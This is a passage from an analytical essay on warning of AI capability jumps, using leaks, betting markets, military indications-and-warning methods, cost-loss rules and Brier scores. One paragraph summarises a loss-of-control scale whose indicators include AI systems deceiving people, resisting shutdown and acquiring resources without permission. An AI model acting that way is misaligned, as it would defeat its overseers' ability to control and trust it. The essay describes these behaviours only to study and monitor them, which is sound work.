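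The same questions apply to everyone else in the debate. Glasswing partners received free access, and some sell protection against hackers. AISLE is in a related business. The curl maintainers had less to gain from either conclusion, which makes their report more credible, although it covers only one unusual program.

### Using leaked material

The leaked draft had headings and a publication date, so it was evidently a planned announcement, with the same bias as the final version. The leak revealed the claim 12 days early but did not make it more reliable. People sometimes trust a leak more than an announcement because the company did not choose to publish it, but here the company had written the text for publication. A leaked table of test results would have been much more informative.

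An analyst should also consider whether the company leaked the material deliberately. That seems unlikely here, because the store contained close to 3,000 unpublished files, including one whose title referred to an employee's parental leave. Few companies would expose such files to promote a product.

Competitive intelligence ethics forbids theft and deception. Members of SCIP, the field's professional association, must obey the law and identify themselves truthfully before an interview under its code. An analyst could use Fortune's article freely under these rules, since it was public and Anthropic had confirmed the main facts.

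Copying the files directly would have been harder to defend because, although no password protected them, a reader could see that Anthropic had not meant to publish them. American trade-secret law can also apply to someone who knowingly uses a secret that got out by mistake. Persuading an employee to hand over a draft would clearly be wrong, for the same reason that an interviewer may not press a rival's former employee for trade secrets.

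Fortune set a fairly good example. It asked a security researcher at Cambridge to assess the material, told Anthropic about the open data store and printed the company's explanation. Anthropic then closed public access. An analyst who comes across such a store can tell the owner, leave personal files alone and record where each fact came from. The case for using a leak is stronger when it reveals a danger to other people, but the analyst can usually pass on the warning without the documents.

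### What betting markets reveal

On Polymarket, a betting website, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. If employees of AI companies bet on their employers' launches, prices could reveal secrets before any announcement.

Some people betting on AI releases have probably used inside information. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, The Information reported. OpenAI later dismissed an employee for using confidential information on betting sites, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not disclose which bets the employee had made.

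The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious bets from 60 accounts in Polymarket's public trading records, going back to March 2023. Many concerned the release dates of OpenAI products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

These clusters are much easier to spot after the launch. To use them as a warning, an analyst needs to know how often groups of new accounts make large bets on launches that do not happen. Unusual Whales' figures do not include that false alarm rate. Anyone willing to lose some money could also create a false signal by betting from a few new accounts.

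A price can also stay wrong while somebody who knows the answer is trading. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential company data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. The bets were about Google's list of the most-searched people, not AI models. Fortune (2026) reported prosecutors' claim that the engineer bet on the musician d4vd to come first while Polymarket put the probability near zero. The engineer has asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). If the allegation is true, a steady price is weak evidence that no insider knows the answer.

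Release dates suit betting markets because many employees know them a few days ahead and the public can easily check the result. Capability is much harder to bet on. Even the developer may be unsure how good a model is, and the two sides of a bet would need to agree on what counts as a jump. A contract on a benchmark score would come closer to a bet on capability, but it could not cover an unreleased model with no public score.

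If the price of a contract on a launch this week rises from 20 to 60 cents, and one launch in ten is a jump in capability, the chance of a jump this week rises from 2% to 6%. That increase reflects only the higher chance of a launch this week, because the price doesn't measure whether this launch is more likely than others to be a jump. The warning would also come only days ahead, too late for most security work.

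A betting market on Mythos's release date could have misled outsiders about the model's capability. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale, citing its hacking ability. An insider who knew how strong the model was might have bet against a public release in April, and an outsider could have taken the falling price as a sign that Anthropic had nothing ready.

Insider bets may also become rarer. In late March 2026, Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI already prohibits its staff from betting on what they know. If the rules work, prices will contain less inside information about launches, and analysts will have even less reason to watch the markets.

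## Issuing a warning and scoring it afterwards

An analyst weighs the test scores, leaks and launches and arrives at a probability, and somebody else usually has to decide what to do about it. Armed forces handle this handover with a method called indications and warning, the indicator-based approach that American intelligence agencies developed after Pearl Harbor. It is the military method most similar to early signal analysis.

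### Indications and warning

Cynthia Grabo was an intelligence analyst for the American government from 1942 to 1980 and wrote a classified textbook on the method in the early 1970s. A shorter public version, *Anticipating Surprise*, came out in 2002. Analysts keep a list of indicators, which are steps that a hostile country would probably take before an attack. Russia took one such step in February 2022, when it set up field hospitals near the Ukrainian border (Copple, 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*). Analysts compare incoming reports with the list, judge how likely an attack is, and then have to tell a policymaker. For Grabo, a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that it is a warning.

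By that standard, a paragraph deep in a weekly report is not a warning, even if it proves accurate. Grabo recalls a meeting where someone pointed out that analysts using indicators had correctly forecast both North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 and China's entry into the war. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, because no one had believed them. Grabo found this unintentionally funny, but the remark follows from her own definition. Correct forecasts alone don't justify her description of the method's record as "demonstrably good", because a method that raised the alarm every month would also have forecast both attacks.

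The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts the method to AI systems that escape human control. It separates indicators, the kinds of behaviour that would point to a loss of control, from indications, the documented cases of that behaviour. The seven indicators include deceiving people, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The paper's scale starts at level 0, where nobody has observed any of them. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, level 2 isolated incidents in real use, level 3 consistent patterns, and level 4 widespread incidents or measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures don't work.

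Separating indicators from indications works equally well for capability jumps. Before Claude Mythos, an analyst worried about hacking could have listed "a model completes the British testers' 32-step network attack" as an indicator. It became an indication in April 2026. Keeping the two in separate columns shows which expected signs have not appeared and keeps the analyst from presenting a plausible danger as an observed one.

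The scale is less useful. It counts incidents without adjusting for how many people are using or testing AI, so the level could rise just because that number grew. It also gives no probability, though the institute argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make the risk a national priority. Whether that is right depends on what would have to be given up to respond.

### When a probability justifies action

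A precaution is worth taking when:

probability of the event > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

With a 10% base rate, an alarm from Ho and colleagues' test for faster AI progress means there is a 21% chance that the acceleration is real. Suppose installing security fixes faster would cost a firm $1 million and prevent $10 million in losses if attackers soon had much stronger models. The ratio of cost to prevented losses is 0.1, which is below 0.21, so the firm should go ahead. Replacing its old systems would cost $5 million and prevent another $10 million in losses. That ratio is 0.5, so the firm should wait.

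The probability after an alarm could be anywhere from 16% to 42%, depending on the test's false alarm rate, but both decisions would be the same across that range. They are more sensitive to the estimated loss. If faster fixes would prevent only $4 million in losses, their ratio would rise to 0.25, and a 21% probability would no longer justify them.

An alarm can be wrong about four times in five and still be valuable. Over 1,000 periods, a firm that always paid for faster fixes would spend $1 billion to prevent $1 billion in losses, and gain nothing. A firm that paid only after an alarm would pay 432 times, spending $432 million to prevent $900 million in losses. The test would therefore be worth about $468,000 per period to that firm.

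The alarm affects only decisions about precautions with ratios between about 0.02 and 0.21. Without an alarm, the chance of an acceleration is just under 2%, so a precaution with a ratio of 0.01 is worth taking anyway. A precaution with a ratio of 0.5 isn't worth taking on this alarm alone. This produces graduated responses much like Ansoff's, from closer watching to costly action. The ratios below are invented.

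| Step for a software security team | Cost ÷ prevented loss | When to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the list of indicators every week | 0.01 | Always |
| Test backups and decide which systems matter most | 0.05 | After an alarm |
| Install fixes within days instead of weeks | 0.1 | After an alarm |
| Replace old systems | 0.5 | When further evidence takes the probability above 50% |

The firm would need another strong, independent clue before replacing its old systems, and by then it may be too late. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes a critical point after which a warning loses value, because people need time to put defences in place. If new systems take nine months to install and the danger is six months away, a firm that waits for better evidence will have wasted its money. The firm can reduce this problem by doing the cheap parts early, such as choosing a supplier and planning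 the move. A government can also draft a law long before it has enough evidence to pass one.

Each step should also have an end date. Otherwise the firm may still be paying for emergency measures years after a false alarm, and they will have cost more than the figure used in the rule.

### How warnings fail

Copple describes a four-part chain from the defence scholar Thomas Mahnken. Somebody has to observe the event, analysts have to interpret it correctly, a decision-maker has to choose to act, and the action has to be the right one. If each part works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 41% of the time.

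Repeated false alarms usually make people slower to respond to each new alarm. Even if the acceleration test works exactly as designed, there is a 39% chance that its first four alarms will all be false. A manager who did not expect this would reasonably conclude that the test was broken. Analysts can limit the damage by telling managers at the start how many alarms will probably be false, and by asking only for cheap steps in response.

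An opponent can deliberately create false alarms. Before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Egypt held annual exercises near the Suez Canal so that Israeli analysts would get used to seeing troops there. AI developers have a similar effect, probably unintentionally, when they call almost every new model their most capable yet.

The same war shows that a fixed list of indicators can be dangerous. Israeli intelligence had an informal checklist, "the Concept", under which Egypt would not attack until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles. Egypt changed its strategy and sent ground forces across the canal without the opening raids on airfields that Israel expected. An AI analyst who watched only for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have made a similar mistake in 2026. A list has failed in this way when the event happens while most of its indicators are absent. Analysts should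 review the list on set dates and record odd observations that match nothing on it.

Vague warnings fail because readers interpret them differently. Copple sat in on a meeting where military planners spent more than 90 minutes trying to define an "unambiguous warning" and disagreed more at the end than at the start. If an analyst writes that a serious jump in AI is "possible soon", one manager may read that as 5% and another as 60%, and only the second would pay for the faster fixes. Asking each manager what probability they understood reveals the difference immediately. A clearer warning would be: "There is a 21% chance that AI progress has sped up since September. We will settle this in June using Epoch AI's index. Install fixes faster, but don't replace the old systems yet."

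Copple mainly argues that planners should stop waiting for certainty. In 1973 Israel counted on 48 hours of clear notice and began a partial call-up of reserves only on the morning of the attack. The cost-to-loss rule is one way to follow Copple's advice, because it shows how uncertain a warning can be and still justify each precaution.

Counting one source several times makes a warning look stronger than it is. The leaked Mythos draft, the spokesperson's confirmation, the fall in share prices and the private briefings to officials all traced back to Anthropic. If a claim of a "step change" raises the probability of a jump from 10% to 18%, counting it four times would raise it to 64%, enough to justify replacing the old systems. When the probability leaps after several stories appear within a few days, it is worth checking whether they share an origin. The analyst should record where each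 clue originated and multiply the odds only once for each origin.

Some recipients reject the premise of a warning, and more evidence of the same kind rarely persuades them. American and British intelligence warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, but France and Germany did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious. Ikani adds that both countries distrusted American intelligence because it had been wrong about Iraq's weapons and had not expected the fall of Kabul. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by a difficult overland route.

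You can recognize this failure when the recipient argues about whether the event could happen at all, instead of how likely it is. An American official in 2024 who was sure that export controls would hold China back might have dismissed another table of DeepSeek's scores, but half an hour using the model might have been more persuasive. It also helps to ask recipients what evidence would change their minds before any warning is needed.

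### Keeping score

A useful record covers every period that the analyst checked, including the quiet ones.

| | The event happened | The event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning | Miss | Correct silence |

For each hit, the analyst also records the lead time, from the warning to the date the change became widely known, and whether it was long enough for the recipient to act.

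This table treats a warning at 21% the same as one at 90%. The Brier score takes the probability into account:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 21% scores 0.62 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the analyst averages them over many forecasts. Perfect foresight scores 0, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

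For rare events, a Brier score of 0.25 is much too easy to beat. If an event happens in 10% of periods, someone who forecasts 10% every time will average 0.09. An analyst who used the acceleration test would forecast 21% after an alarm and 2% otherwise, and would average about 0.081. That is only slightly better, although the test was worth $468,000 a period to the firm in the example. The Brier score measures only accuracy, so the record should also include what each warning cost and what it saved.

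The larger difficulty is the small number of events. An analyst who ran the test every quarter for ten years would get about 17 alarms, three or four of them right, which is too few to say much about the method. Analysts can get more data by pooling their records and by forecasting smaller, more frequent results, such as the next model's score on a particular benchmark.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

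On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but growth might have sped up recently, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance each to a result below about 15 hours and a result above about 40 hours.

Seven weeks later Cotra called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model could also at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

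In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The year is not over, so the results below are provisional.

| | Forecast of 14 January | Guess of 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon by the end of 2026 | Median of 24 hours | Over 100 hours |
| Stated probability | 50% for more than 24 hours | None |
| METR's latest figure | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Result so far | Hit | False alarm |
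| Lead time | 310 days | None |
| Brier score | 0.11 | Impossible to calculate |

The lead time ends on the day METR published its figure. The January forecast counts as a hit because it is treated as a warning that horizons would pass 24 hours, though at 50% the warning was borderline. The Brier score uses all three of Cotra's probabilities: 80% for more than 15 hours, 50% for more than 24 and 20% for more than 40. The result was 27 hours, so these score 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.11.

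By these figures, the forecast Cotra had given up on was very good. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow from 24 to 27 hours in less than three weeks. The March guess looks like an overreaction to one noisy measurement.

The measure used in this comparison changed during the year. According to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the best models had effectively reached the top of METR's range by July. METR later added much longer tasks. Cotra's March guess was about tasks like the older ones, so the new figure is not a fair test of it.

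METR also corrects its own calculations, and fixing one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Another correction of that size would reduce 27 hours to less than 22, below Cotra's median, but her Brier score would still be 0.11. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would increase 27 hours to between 35 and 40. A systematic error in the human times could change the result by a factor of 2.3, to about 12 or 62 hours. Either would be outside Cotra's range and raise her score to 0.31. A forecaster should therefore name the version of the measure that will decide the result, as well as the organisation that publishes it.

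One good forecast also proves little about a forecaster, especially when all three probabilities depend on a single result. But Cotra published numbers, so anyone can check them. By contrast, Wiblin cites the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and compared them to a powerful alien tool two months later. Many experts changed their minds at about the same time, but nobody can score remarks like these.

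Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. If it doesn't, that forecast will score 0.01, but a 1% forecast made without any thought will score even better. Only a long series of such forecasts could show whether 10% was about right.

### Success and failure by degrees

Because an accurate warning can still achieve nothing, Ikani grades warnings on three dimensions: the analysis, the process of getting the warning to decision-makers, and the political response. Each has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, and complete failure. Washington's handling of the Ukraine warning counts as a full success even though the invasion went ahead, because the Biden administration received an accurate warning in time and accepted it.

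In the table, only that first row follows Ikani's own judgement. The others are rough applications of the same grades.

| Warning | Analysis | Process | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ukraine, in Washington | Full success | Full success | Full success |
| Invasion of Ukraine, in Paris and Berlin | Full success | Full success | Complete failure |
| DeepSeek's progress in 2024, in Washington | Near success | Complete failure | Untested |
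| Claude Mythos, among Anthropic's partners | Near success | Near success | Near success |

Some outsiders had understood the DeepSeek case well, and calling it simply a failure would hide that. There is little sign that their knowledge reached senior officials, so better analysis would not have helped much. In Paris and Berlin, faster delivery would not have helped either.

Improving a warning on one dimension can also weaken it on another. An analyst who simplifies a warning to persuade a minister may make it less accurate, and one who sends it sooner has less time to check it.

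Ikani's grades don't cover warnings about events that never happen, so they can't replace the count of false alarms. They also require judgement after the event, which leaves room for hindsight bias. A successful warning can look like a false alarm if it leads people to prevent the danger. This is less of a problem for capability jumps than for wars, because a firm installing its fixes early doesn't stop a developer from building a stronger model. The analyst can still check whether the jump happened, even if nobody can tell how many break-ins the fixes prevented.

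### Who could keep watch

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, recommends standing teams of trusted experts, rehearsed response plans, and continuous scanning of publications, patents and commercial activity, but it does not give all these jobs to one organisation. It attributes Washington's surprise at DeepSeek to too little contact between officials and AI researchers, most of whom were not surprised. A standing team would address this lack of contact directly.

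They are too optimistic in saying that public sources provide ample early warning of new technologies. That was largely true of DeepSeek, which published its methods, but it is much less true of an American developer with a powerful unreleased model. The choice of host therefore depends partly on what each possible host can see.

| Possible host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Sees its own unreleased models | Has an interest in what outsiders believe |
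| Outside evaluator, such as METR | Sometimes gets inside access | The developer may redact the evidence |
| Public research group, such as Epoch AI | Can publish its data and forecasts | Sees mostly released models |
| Government unit | Can receive secret reports and brief ministers | May keep its warnings and mistakes secret |
| A firm's own security team | Knows what precautions would cost the firm | Has little time for AI research |

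The AI Futures Project, a private group, already does part of this work. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced tentative plans for quarterly forecasts of AI progress, and moved one member's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November the group revised its forecasts again after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called this much acceleration from AI "very unexpected". The group now thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Even its most bullish member had previously given only a 50% chance of that before 2029. The group's regular monitoring had therefore given no clear warning of the acceleration, which it learned about from an evaluator with inside access. Its dated probabilities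 do at least let readers see how large the surprise was.

A government unit with access to confidential reports would be better placed to warn about unreleased models. One precedent is the US post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, which Ikani notes existed from 1978 to 2011. According to the preface to Grabo's book, agencies tend to treat warning as a by-product of their other work, and a dedicated post avoids this problem.

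Langan Riekhof and Lin would add an official devil's advocate, whose job is to make decision-makers prepare for events that seem unlikely. The foreword to Grabo's book supports this by noting that accurate warnings have usually come from a minority. But most minority views are presumably wrong, and people soon learn to ignore someone whose job is to disagree. The devil's advocate should therefore give probabilities and have them scored like everyone else's.

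Whoever issues the warnings should not also score them, because a missed jump is embarrassing and a vague forecast is easy to reinterpret. A public research group could score a government unit's forecasts once they are no longer secret. Langan Riekhof and Lin also want reviews to ask why decision-makers ignored warnings and what harm their inaction caused. The record therefore has to include who received each warning, when, and what they decided to do.
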